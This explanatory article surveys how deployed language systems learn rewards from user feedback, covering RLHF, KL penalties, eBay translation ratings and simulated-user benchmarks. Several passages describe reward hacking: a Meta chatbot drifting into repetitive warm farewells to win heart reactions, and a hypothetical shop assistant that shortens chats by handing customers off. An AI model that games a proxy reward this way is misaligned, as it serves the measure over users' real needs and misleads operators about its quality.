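# Learning reward signals from user feedback in deployed language systems

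## What does it mean to learn a reward from users?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. In their early successes, in video games and simulated robotics, designers wrote the scoring rule before training started. A chatbot, translator or coding assistant in everyday use has no such rule, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a customer's complaint. Its operator does have users' reactions, such as stars, thumbs, heart emojis, edits, rephrased questions and abandoned sessions. Learning a reward from users means turning these reactions into a scoring rule and then training the system on it.

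The idea of using people's judgements in place of a written rule is older than chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same approach to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who give the feedback are mostly hired to do so. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, pointed to another source of feedback in the records that deployed systems already collect, which operators mostly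 used for a one-off quality check and then forgot.

### A customer-service assistant

A customer might ask a shop's automated assistant, "Where is my refund?" After the assistant replies, the customer can react with a thumb or a heart, rephrase the question, or leave. We call the conversation before the reply the input, $x$, and the reply the output, $y$.

The assistant's language model is a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives each possible reply $y$ a probability given the input $x$. The model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The number of possible replies is enormous. Kreutzer and colleagues put it at $30{,}000^{100}$ for a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and sentences of up to 100 tokens.

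A *reward function*, $r(x, y)$, is a rule that scores a reply. The *expected reward* of a policy is its average score over the inputs it receives and the replies it would give. The shop has no reward function, only customers' reactions. A thumb or a heart is *explicit feedback*, a judgement the customer gives on purpose. Rephrasing and leaving are *implicit feedback*, behaviour that has to be interpreted as a judgement. The interpretation is not obvious, because a customer who leaves may have got the answer or given up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a language model grade such reactions from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right), and tells the model to treat silence, moving on without a word, and thanks only for the effort as no verdict.

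A user's reaction, whatever its form, is only about the reply they were shown. This is called *bandit feedback*, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine they just played. The shop stores each input, the reply shown and the feedback in an *interaction log*. The version of the assistant that wrote those replies is the *logging policy*. Training is *off-policy* if a new version learns from the old version's replies, and *on-policy* if it learns from its own.

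Training needs scores for far more replies than customers will ever rate. The usual solution is a *reward model*, a separate model trained on the feedback to predict scores for unrated replies. Christiano and colleagues used a learned reward because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive. With the learned reward, they needed human judgements on less than 1% of what their systems did.

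People can also supply *demonstrations*, which are examples of the desired reply that a person has written or corrected. *Supervised fine-tuning*, also called behaviour cloning, trains the model to give demonstrated replies a high probability. A *warm start* begins reinforcement learning from a policy already trained this way or on earlier logs. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead uses demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. If the shop's best human agents always check the order before they promise a refund, IRL searches for a scoring rule that makes checking first the best policy.

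### The training objective

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the objective in its common form:

$$
J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The outer average runs over inputs drawn from $\rho$, which for the shop is the mix of messages its customers send. The inner one runs over replies drawn from the policy, and it is the expected reward; in practice $r$ is usually the reward model's prediction. The rest is the *KL penalty*, a cost that keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

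$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]
$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours replies the reference rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the assistant has only three replies to the refund question.

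| Reply | Probability now | Share of customers who would approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: "Refunds take five to ten working days." | 0.50 | 20% |
| B: "We sent yours on Tuesday; expect it by Friday." | 0.30 | 80% |
| C: "I'll pass you to a colleague." | 0.20 | 30% |

If approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the current policy's expected reward is 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.40. A policy that always gave reply B would have an expected reward of 0.80, but its KL from the current policy would be log(1/0.30), or about 1.20. Switching to that policy would raise the objective from 0.40 to 0.68 (0.80 − 0.12) if $\beta$ is 0.1, but lower it to 0.20 (0.80 − 0.60) if $\beta$ is 0.5.

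The penalty is needed because the reward is an estimate, and a policy can raise an estimate without improving anything. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a Meta chatbot model was trained on predicted heart reactions, too much optimisation produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". A shop assistant could similarly learn to say warm goodbyes without giving customers their refunds. The penalty discourages this kind of drift because the reference policy rarely signs off like this. But it does not correct the reward, and the Meta model's training setup already included a KL penalty. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that many developers now switch the penalty off when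 they train reasoning models on answers that a program can verify, which fits the view that the penalty protects against a reward that developers do not fully trust.

### One rating, one update

The policy-gradient family of algorithms raises the expected reward by many small steps. For one reply with one score, and leaving the penalty aside, the step is

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)
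$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, gives the direction to move the parameters to make this reply more likely. The score $r$, minus a baseline $b$ such as the average score so far, determines how far to move them. The baseline reduces noise. Kreutzer and colleagues also stress that if scores run from 0 to 1 and there is no baseline, no reply is ever pushed down, however bad it was.

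Give the toy policy one parameter per reply, and let the probability of a reply be the exponential of its parameter divided by the sum of the three exponentials. The gradient for reply B is then 1 minus B's own probability for B's parameter, and minus the reply's probability for each of the others: −0.50 for A, +0.70 for B, −0.20 for C. The assistant shows reply B and the customer taps a heart, so $r = 1$. The baseline is 0.4 and the learning rate is 1, which makes the multiplier 0.6 and the changes −0.30, +0.42 and −0.12. Converted back into probabilities, B rises from 0.300 to 0.455, A falls to 0.369 and C to 0.177. The expected reward goes from 0.40 to 0.49 on the strength of one tap. (The learning rate is absurdly high, so that the change is visible.)

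Now suppose the same reply, B, goes to one of the 20% of customers who do not approve of it. The score is 0, the multiplier is −0.4, and B's probability drops to 0.215. Most of the lost probability goes to A, which rises to 0.579, even though customers like A least and nobody has rated it. The expected reward falls to 0.35. Over many ratings the steps average out in the right direction, but any single step can go the wrong way, and a complaint about one reply doesn't show which other reply would have been better.

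The KL penalty has no effect on the first step because the policy still equals its reference. The heart then raises B's probability from 0.300 to 0.455, so the log ratio for B becomes log(0.455/0.300), or about 0.42. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the next heart for B counts as roughly 0.96 instead of 1.

### Three sources of supervision, and what they cost

A demonstration is an example of what to do, and it has to be written by somebody competent, which in the shop would be an experienced service agent. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and their demonstration set covered about 13,000 training prompts. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering model that used a web browser, contractors needed about 15 minutes per demonstration, and most had at least an undergraduate degree.

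A paid comparison records which of two outputs an annotator judged better. The annotator reads several replies to the same input and ranks them or picks one. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine replies each on about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The standard argument for comparisons is that judging a reply is easier than writing one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind the method, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adds that asking users for full demonstrations at scale would be prohibitively expensive.

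How much easier it is to compare outputs than to produce them depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each a second or two long. The *WebGPT* contractors took about ten minutes per comparison, only a third less time than writing an answer took. Preference data is also expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000.

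User feedback records how one output shown to the user went. Users provide it for free while doing something else, either with a tap or without deliberate effort, but explicit feedback can be rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, or about one in a thousand. Follow-up messages are more plentiful, but many contain no judgement. *WildReward* (2026), which uses a model to sort users' follow-ups into graded labels, classifies "Okay, next question." as neutral or unclear. In such cases, it lets the grading model label the assistant's reply based on its quality, so the label reflects the model's opinion of the reply rather than the user's.

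These sources differ more in the form of the judgement than in who makes it. A user who corrects a draft before sending it produces something close to a demonstration. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked them to choose one, which is the kind of comparison annotators are paid to make. Lambert reproduces one such pair and notes that the two answers were nearly the same, so the choice between them provides little information.

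### Users and annotators

In standard RLHF, the judgements come from people hired to make them. For InstructGPT, contract labellers wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and ranked outputs to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to maximise the reward model's score. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, but Ouyang and colleagues note that the labellers were not the users who had written them and might misread what those users wanted. They describe the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

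The InstructGPT paper tested whether the model had merely fitted the tastes of the people who trained it. A separate set of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labellers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the new labellers came from the same vendors, so the test covers other annotators but not customers. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it perilous to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, since success shows that the model fits their judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters.

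The shop's customer knows what the question meant and will know by Friday whether the money arrived. A hired annotator has to guess at both, but has written instructions, is paid to judge dull cases as well as striking ones, and can approve a correct refusal that would annoy the person who received it. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores for this reason. They still argue that the aim should be to satisfy users rather than annotators, and they call for a move from "human feedback" to "user feedback".

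Their own system relied only partly on user feedback. It started from an instruction-trained model and kept two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, both trained on expert annotators' comparisons. With these in place, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them in a live test. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another production chatbot, considers its models of user signals too open to reward hacking for direct reinforcement learning and uses them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) is more optimistic and proposes that deployed models learn continually from their users' conversations, although its experiments used a fixed dataset.

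Kreutzer and colleagues objected in 2020 that warm starts and IRL bring back the extra supervision that reinforcement learning was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection matters only if that supervision can be avoided. Can the signals users leave behind replace demonstrations and paid comparisons, or only supplement them?

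## How does a deployed system differ from a benchmark with a fixed reward?

An Atari game updates its score automatically. A learning program can read the score after every move and easily start another game, so it can play badly for as long as it needs to. A robot simulator also provides a reward at every step, using a formula the designer wrote. When a shop uses a language system to answer refund requests, customers rate few of the replies, and every bad reply goes to someone who wants their money back.

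In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester listed nine challenges of using reinforcement learning outside simulators. They had robots, data-centre cooling and recommender systems in mind, but each challenge has a counterpart in deployed language systems.

| Challenge | In the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Training from fixed logs | The new version learns from replies the old version chose |
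| Few samples from the live system | Every trial reply goes to a real customer |
| Very large state and action spaces | The model can write an astronomical number of replies |
| Safety constraints | The assistant must not reveal another customer's address |
| Hidden or changing state | Nobody sees what the customer is thinking, and return policies change |
| Unspecified, multi-objective or risk-sensitive rewards | The owner wants correct, quick, cheap and polite service |
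| Operators who want explanations | A manager asks why the assistant refused a refund |
| Real-time decisions | The customer is waiting |
| Delays | The refund arrives days after the chat |

A live system has no separate place to practise. Operators therefore allow few experiments, and the log covers only a small part of what the assistant could have said. Feedback is scarcer still. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest two measurements for this situation:

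$$
J^{\text{start}} = R(\mathrm{Train}(D_{\pi_B})), \qquad J^{\text{eff}} = \min |D| \ \text{ such that } \ R(\mathrm{Train}(D)) > R_{\min}
$$

Here $D_{\pi_B}$ is the log of the previous system, $\mathrm{Train}$ is the learning procedure and $R$ is the total reward of the resulting policy. $J^{\text{start}}$ matters because owners often refuse to run a policy on the live system until it meets a minimum standard. $J^{\text{eff}}$ is the smallest amount of data needed to train a policy that exceeds that standard, $R_{\min}$. Both formulas contain $R$, which anyone can compute in a simulator, but the shop would have to settle its reward function before it could compute $R$.

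Customers' wishes and moods affect the outcome too, but the assistant receives only text. The usual formalism separates the true state $s$ from the observation $x$, which occurs with probability $O(x \mid s)$. A customer who still wants the parcel and one who would rather have the money may both type "Where is my order?", and the same reply $y$ may please one and annoy the other. A reward model given only $x$ and $y$ can at best learn an average of the two reactions. More context, such as the order record, helps but won't show whether the customer read the reply to the end. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe the same difficulty in recommender systems, where it may be unclear whether a user saw a recommendation or ignored it because it was poor.

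Delayed rewards did less harm in simulation than one might expect. The 2020 experiments trained two strong algorithms on four simulated control tasks and withheld rewards for up to 100 time steps. On the simpler tasks, performance fell significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps, though on a simulated humanoid it fell quickly. But a simulator always delivers the reward eventually, whereas a customer whose refund arrives on Friday may not message the shop, so the shop often gets no reward signal when the outcome is delayed.

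That 2020 paper also turned eight of the nine challenges (all but explainability) into an open benchmark, and found that strong algorithms failed quickly when several challenges were combined, even in mild form. But the reward was still a formula. A benchmark designer can add delays, noise and extra objectives, but has to define the scoring before anyone can run the benchmark, so an unspecified reward is hard to include.

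### Not knowing what is wanted, and wanting several things

The 2019 list groups unspecified and multi-objective rewards together, but they are different problems. A reward is unspecified when nobody can say what a good output is. The shop's owner may be unable to describe a good answer to an angry customer, and two experienced managers may disagree about the same reply. Kreutzer and colleagues note that in text generation generally, an input can have many valid outputs, and people judge them differently depending on context and taste.

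Objectives can conflict even when everyone can say exactly what they want. The owner of a system that handles refunds may want correct refunds and short waits, and may measure both perfectly, but checking an order takes time. The owner has to decide how many seconds of waiting a correct refund is worth, since further measurement can't determine this. Ambiguous goals are a separate problem, and resolving them requires evidence about what people value. Some language tasks have neither problem. For example, if a system translates questions into database queries, and only one query returns the right answer, a program can check the answer.

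Owners also tend to discover objectives late. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that when developers train a system on one metric, they find others that they also need to maintain or improve. The old system probably kept those other qualities at an acceptable level without being trained to, so nobody measured them. Suppose the shop trains its assistant to keep conversations short. Under the old version, short conversations were mostly the ones in which the customer got an answer quickly, so length seemed a fair measure of service. But the assistant can also shorten a conversation by passing the customer to a human agent in its first reply. Training will lead it to do this, and the owner will learn that hand-offs matter when the queue for human agents grows.

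The old version rarely behaved this way, so the problem would have been hard to foresee from its logs. The 2019 paper describes a similar problem with safety, where operators often assume constraints without ever specifying them and violations are likely to be very rare in the logs.

### Scoring each objective separately

For several objectives, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose a simple form of evaluation. Let the overall reward be a weighted sum of $K$ components, such as helpfulness, safety and speed:

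$$
r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j\, r_j(x,y)
$$

A developer could report only the average of $r$. They recommend reporting a vector instead, with one entry per component. Their version adds up each component over the steps of an episode. For single replies it becomes

$$
\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \big(\mathbb{E}[r_1(x,y)],\ \ldots,\ \mathbb{E}[r_K(x,y)]\big)
$$

Suppose system A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety, and system B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the totals are

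$$
A:\ 0.9w + 0.6(1-w) = 0.6 + 0.3w, \qquad B:\ 0.7w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9 - 0.2w
$$

The totals are equal when $0.5w = 0.3$, so both systems score 0.78 at $w = 0.6$. With equal weights, B wins by 0.80 to 0.75. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, A wins by 0.81 to 0.76. A table with only one total for each system would hide that the winner depends on the weight. The vector also shows when the weights don't matter. A system that scored 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety would lose to both A and B whatever weights the owner chose.

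Training still needs some rule for combining the objectives, and the vector neither supplies one nor resolves ambiguity. Suppose A's 0.9 for helpfulness came from customers' thumbs ratings, and a check of which refunds actually arrived would have given A only 0.75 and left B at 0.7. A would then rank above B only if helpfulness had a weight above about 0.86, instead of 0.6. An owner who had carefully and correctly settled on a weight of 0.7 would have picked A when B was better, because the ratings overstated A's helpfulness.

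Averages over users can mislead, just as averages over objectives can. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend scoring each group of users separately and looking at the worst outcomes as well as the mean, because a recommender system has to work for every user.

### The objection of 2020

Kreutzer and colleagues asked why so few researchers had studied how to learn from real users' feedback. They suspected that fixed reward functions in research environments were part of the reason. In the real world, they wrote, there is rarely one clearly defined reward function that it would be enough to optimise. The 2019 paper had suggested warm-starting a system so that it needs fewer samples, and recovering its reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kreutzer and colleagues thought these suggestions seemed straightforward, "but they require additional supervision signals that RL was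 supposed to alleviate."

Kreutzer and colleagues object to the supervision that both remedies require, but they do not claim that either one fails or estimate how much supervision it needs. In the same paper, they themselves suggest a warm start, which means pre-training a policy on whatever supervised data is available so that it starts with reasonable outputs.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019) propose expert demonstrations for when samples are scarce, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for when the reward is unspecified. Starting from demonstrations would spare a shop's chatbot many bad early conversations, but the shop would still have no reward for further training. IRL would give the shop a candidate reward, but its developers would still need to train a policy on it. Some developers may need only one of the two. For instance, a coding assistant whose answers a program can test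 already has a usable reward, and may need demonstrations only to get started.

How much of the supervision is "additional" depends on what the company deploying the system already has. The previous system in $J^{\text{start}}$ can be a team of human operators. If the shop's service agents answered chats for years before the assistant arrived, the archive already contains thousands of demonstrations, which the shop paid for as customer service. A new company would have to commission them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues conclude by calling for close work with experts to formulate the reward, set the safety constraints and collect demonstrations.

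### Benchmarks with simulated users

Benchmark designers have since added simulated users. In τ-bench (2024), which tests airline and retail customer service, a language model plays a customer with private instructions. The system being tested talks to this customer and looks up and changes records. A program then checks the final state of the database and returns a reward of 1 or 0. *UserBench* (2025) adds simulated users who start with a vague request and reveal their preferences gradually. *UserRL* (2025) uses simulated users for training as well as testing, with rewards for single turns and for whole conversations.

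Such benchmarks do much to relieve the shortage of samples. Jain and Sandhu (2026) estimate in *UserProxyBench* that an inexpensive model can play the customer in 64,000 training conversations for about $1,100. Training still needs a warm start, though. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), UserRL begins with supervised fine-tuning to keep training from collapsing early.

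The value of simulating users depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2, the agent in both cases, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to deal with. They gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote short messages in 1.0% of its turns, compared with 29.0% for people.

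Simulated customers show too little impatience and complain too rarely. This is a problem for learning from user feedback, because these are among the signals a deployed system would learn from.

Simulated users can make a task harder as well as easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded in only 39.0%. Luck probably explains some of the rise from 0% to 30.8%, since an agent that fails five times might succeed on the sixth. It is a less plausible explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

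The same study shows why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wanted separate scores for each group of users. The agent's average success rate with American participants was 45.2%, but 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

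The choice of simulator also affects the reward. Jain and Sandhu kept the agent fixed, had seven models play the customer, and saw the average reward range from 0.644 to 0.796. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average and still received the full reward. An agent trained with such customers could learn that it doesn't need to ask questions, although Jain and Sandhu did not train one to test this.

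τ-bench's automatic reward often disagrees with users' own judgement of whether a conversation succeeded. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants to judge each conversation and compared the answers with the reward. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successes, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The reward was also nearly unrelated to their ratings of efficiency and other qualities. The automatic check could still be right in these cases, because a customer may leave happy with a booking that the agent has recorded incorrectly, and these participants were playing a role with no money at stake. However, other researchers have found errors in some τ-bench tasks and rewards. Passing a database check and satisfying the customer are evidently different objectives, and τ-bench scores only the database check.

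Replacing the database check with a simulated customer's opinion also introduces bias. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations higher than people did for interaction quality, but slightly lower for task success. Model judges do better on some narrower questions, such as whether a search result is relevant. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, a language model's relevance judgements ranked search systems in much the same order as those of NIST, the US standards institute, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement). The same model imitated users unconvincingly, writing 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8.

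Developers can train better simulators. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one at Meta on human conversations and on users' own accounts of what they were thinking. They report that purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 points of the success rate with people on τ-bench, while off-the-shelf models missed it by at least 14.9. The comparison may be flawed, because they give the success rate with people as 63.6% for GPT-5.5, but Zhou and colleagues measured that figure with GPT-5.2. If the human conversations did involve GPT-5.2, part of the gap comes from the change of agent. Agents trained with the new simulator did better with nine other simulated users, but the paper reports no test of these agents with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also found that the simulators that best imitated people did not always produce the most realistic outcomes.

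In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether training an assistant with simulated users helps real ones. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One copy trained with a language model prompted to act like a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Then 283 people compared the assistants. The copy trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

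On a separate benchmark of real users' requests, the advantage of the fine-tuned simulator was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. One would expect this pattern if realistic users matter most where there is no correct answer to check. The logs of real users produced this advantage, but only by providing realistic conversation partners. The reward came from two language models that scored each conversation against a fixed rubric and were given a summary of the user's goal that was hidden from the assistant. A language model had written these summaries from the logged conversations. An operator with logs could do the same, but would be relying on a model's interpretation of what each user wanted.

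## What do users' signals measure, and how reliable are they?

Researchers have tested several kinds of user feedback and found that it often doesn't reflect the quality of the reply. A customer might give the shop's assistant five stars because the reply was accurate, or because the refund had already arrived and the customer was in a good mood. An operator who trains on the stars assumes that they reflect the quality of the reply in both cases.

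### The signals and their causes

Three studies indicate how much feedback users leave. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) uses star ratings and clicks collected from eBay, which translates English product titles into Spanish. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) searches chat logs for messages in which users comment, unprompted, on the previous reply.

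| Signal | What it may be evidence of | How often it occurs | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stars | The user's opinion of the output | 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles on eBay | Feelings about the product or the delivery |
| Thumbs | Approval or disapproval of one reply | About 2% of BlenderBot 3's replies up, 2% down | Testing the bot, or disliking a correct answer |
| Emoji reactions | Enjoyment or warmth | Hearts on 0.1% of messages in Han and colleagues' data | A friendly tone |
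| Clicks | The output looked relevant | 164,065 usable clicks on eBay, 15% of those collected | The picture, the price or the position in the list |
| Copying or sharing | The output was usable as it stood | No count in these studies | Copying it to check it, or to make fun of it |
| Edits | Something needed changing | No count in these studies | Personal style, or facts the system never had |
| Follow-up messages | The reply was wrong or incomplete, or occasionally welcome | 77 of 223 conversations in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample | A change of mind, or simply the next question |
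| Return visits | The service was worth using again | No count in these studies | A new problem, or the old one still unsolved |

In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using edits and copying as feedback because neither interrupts the user. They suggest reading a correction as a negative signal and unchanged copying as a positive one. But an edit can leave the substance of a draft intact, as when a service agent only changes "Dear Ms Ruiz" to "Hi Ana".

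Return visits are harder still to interpret. Someone who opens a translation app every day probably finds it useful, but a customer who opens a shop's refund chat every day probably hasn't received the refund. Return visits would therefore need a positive weight in the first product and a negative weight in the second.

A user's silence is also weak evidence that a reply was good. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset. Earlier annotators had marked 48 bot errors in this sample, but users had responded with only 11 complaints, corrections or similar messages. An operator who counted every unchallenged reply as a success would have rewarded most of the errors.

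### Reliability and validity

A rating is *reliable* if two people give the same output similar scores, or if one person gives it similar scores on two occasions. It is *valid* if it measures what the operator wants to measure. If a hundred shoppers all give a translated product listing five stars because they like the photo, their ratings are perfectly reliable but not valid as a measure of translation quality, because they contain no information about the translation.

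Researchers usually measure reliability with a statistic that corrects for lucky agreement. One of them is kappa:

$$
\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}
$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha has the same endpoints but works with disagreement:

$$
\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}
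$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, while the usual kappa treats both disagreements as equal.

### Stars on eBay

Visitors to an eBay product page could hover over the Spanish title, see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the ratings for each title, and 58% of the titles had an average of exactly five stars.

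To check these ratings, the researchers asked three expert bilingual annotators to rate 1,000 of the titles, chosen to balance high and low scores. The annotators barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12. If all five scores were equally common, they would have matched on about 30% of titles, compared with 20% by chance. This kappa treats near misses as disagreements, so the annotators may have been closer than it suggests. Their average scores had almost no relationship with the users' average scores, with a correlation of −0.05.

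The experts' own disagreement weakens this comparison, since even perfect user ratings would correlate poorly with inconsistent expert judgments. So the researchers also asked three other annotators an easier question, which was whether each of 2,000 user ratings was reasonable. Agreement among the annotators rose to a kappa of 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted 42.3% of the ratings. They mostly accepted the high ones and rejected the low ones.

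In one of the paper's examples, users gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds one star, while experts gave it 4.66. The translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the purple variety to the green one. A gardener might well agree with the users' rating. In other cases, the picture, the product or a bad delivery may have lowered the score, and the log doesn't record which.

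The researchers then tested whether a translation system could learn from the users' star ratings. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference. Their starting system, which had not been trained on product titles, scored 28.38. After offline training on the star ratings, it scored 28.19. When they shuffled the ratings at random among the translations and trained again, they got the same score, so the real ratings were no more useful than random ones for training this system.

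A second algorithm added a reward model trained on the star ratings. BLEU hardly changed, at 28.41, but the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference rose from about 58 to 64 per 100 words. Yet the reward model's estimate of quality rose, because it gave high scores to translations with serious mistakes.

Training on logged translations did help, even when the star ratings were ignored. eBay's log contained thousands of product titles translated by its production system, and training on all of them as if they were correct raised BLEU to 34.47. Keeping only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The differences between these three scores were not statistically significant, and the improvement came from training on product titles, which were new to the system.

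### Words from the search box

In the same study, a signal that users never intended as feedback worked better. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, the log contains the shopper's own words and a title that looked relevant.

Suppose someone searches for a bicycle lock by typing "candado bicicleta". The query translator turns "candado" into "lock", but the title translator turns "lock" into "cerradura", the kind of lock found on a door. The translated title contains one of the two query words, so its *query recall* is 0.5. A translation that used "candado" would score 1. Kreutzer and colleagues used these matches to reward individual words, which is more precise than giving the whole title one score.

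| System | BLEU | Query recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting system | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Trained on the star log, stars ignored | 34.47 | 62.92 |
| Trained on the search log, queries ignored | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Trained on the search log with word rewards | 34.52 | 68.12 |

Nearly all of the six-point gain in BLEU again came from seeing product titles. The feedback itself raised query recall from about 63% to 68%. (The paper's text gives the total gain in recall as 12 points, but its table of results puts it at 22, of which the word rewards account for about five.)

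This signal is more valid than the star ratings because a shopper who wants to find a bicycle lock has a reason to describe it well. It is also much narrower. It had to be combined with ordinary supervised training, since a system rewarded only for query words would learn to output nothing else. The evaluation measured query recall and translation quality, but not whether shoppers found products faster.

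### Five stars or a choice of two?

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the failure on eBay came from the ratings rather than the learning method, because the same methods had worked in simulations on product titles with clean rewards. They set out to collect better ratings.

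Sixteen university students rated 800 machine translations of German TED talk sentences one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared them in pairs. Some items appeared twice, which showed how consistent each student was.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between raters, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after standardising each one | 0.28 | Not available |
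| After also dropping the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| After dropping inconsistent raters instead | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |
| Same rater, same item, two occasions | 0.40 | 0.51 |

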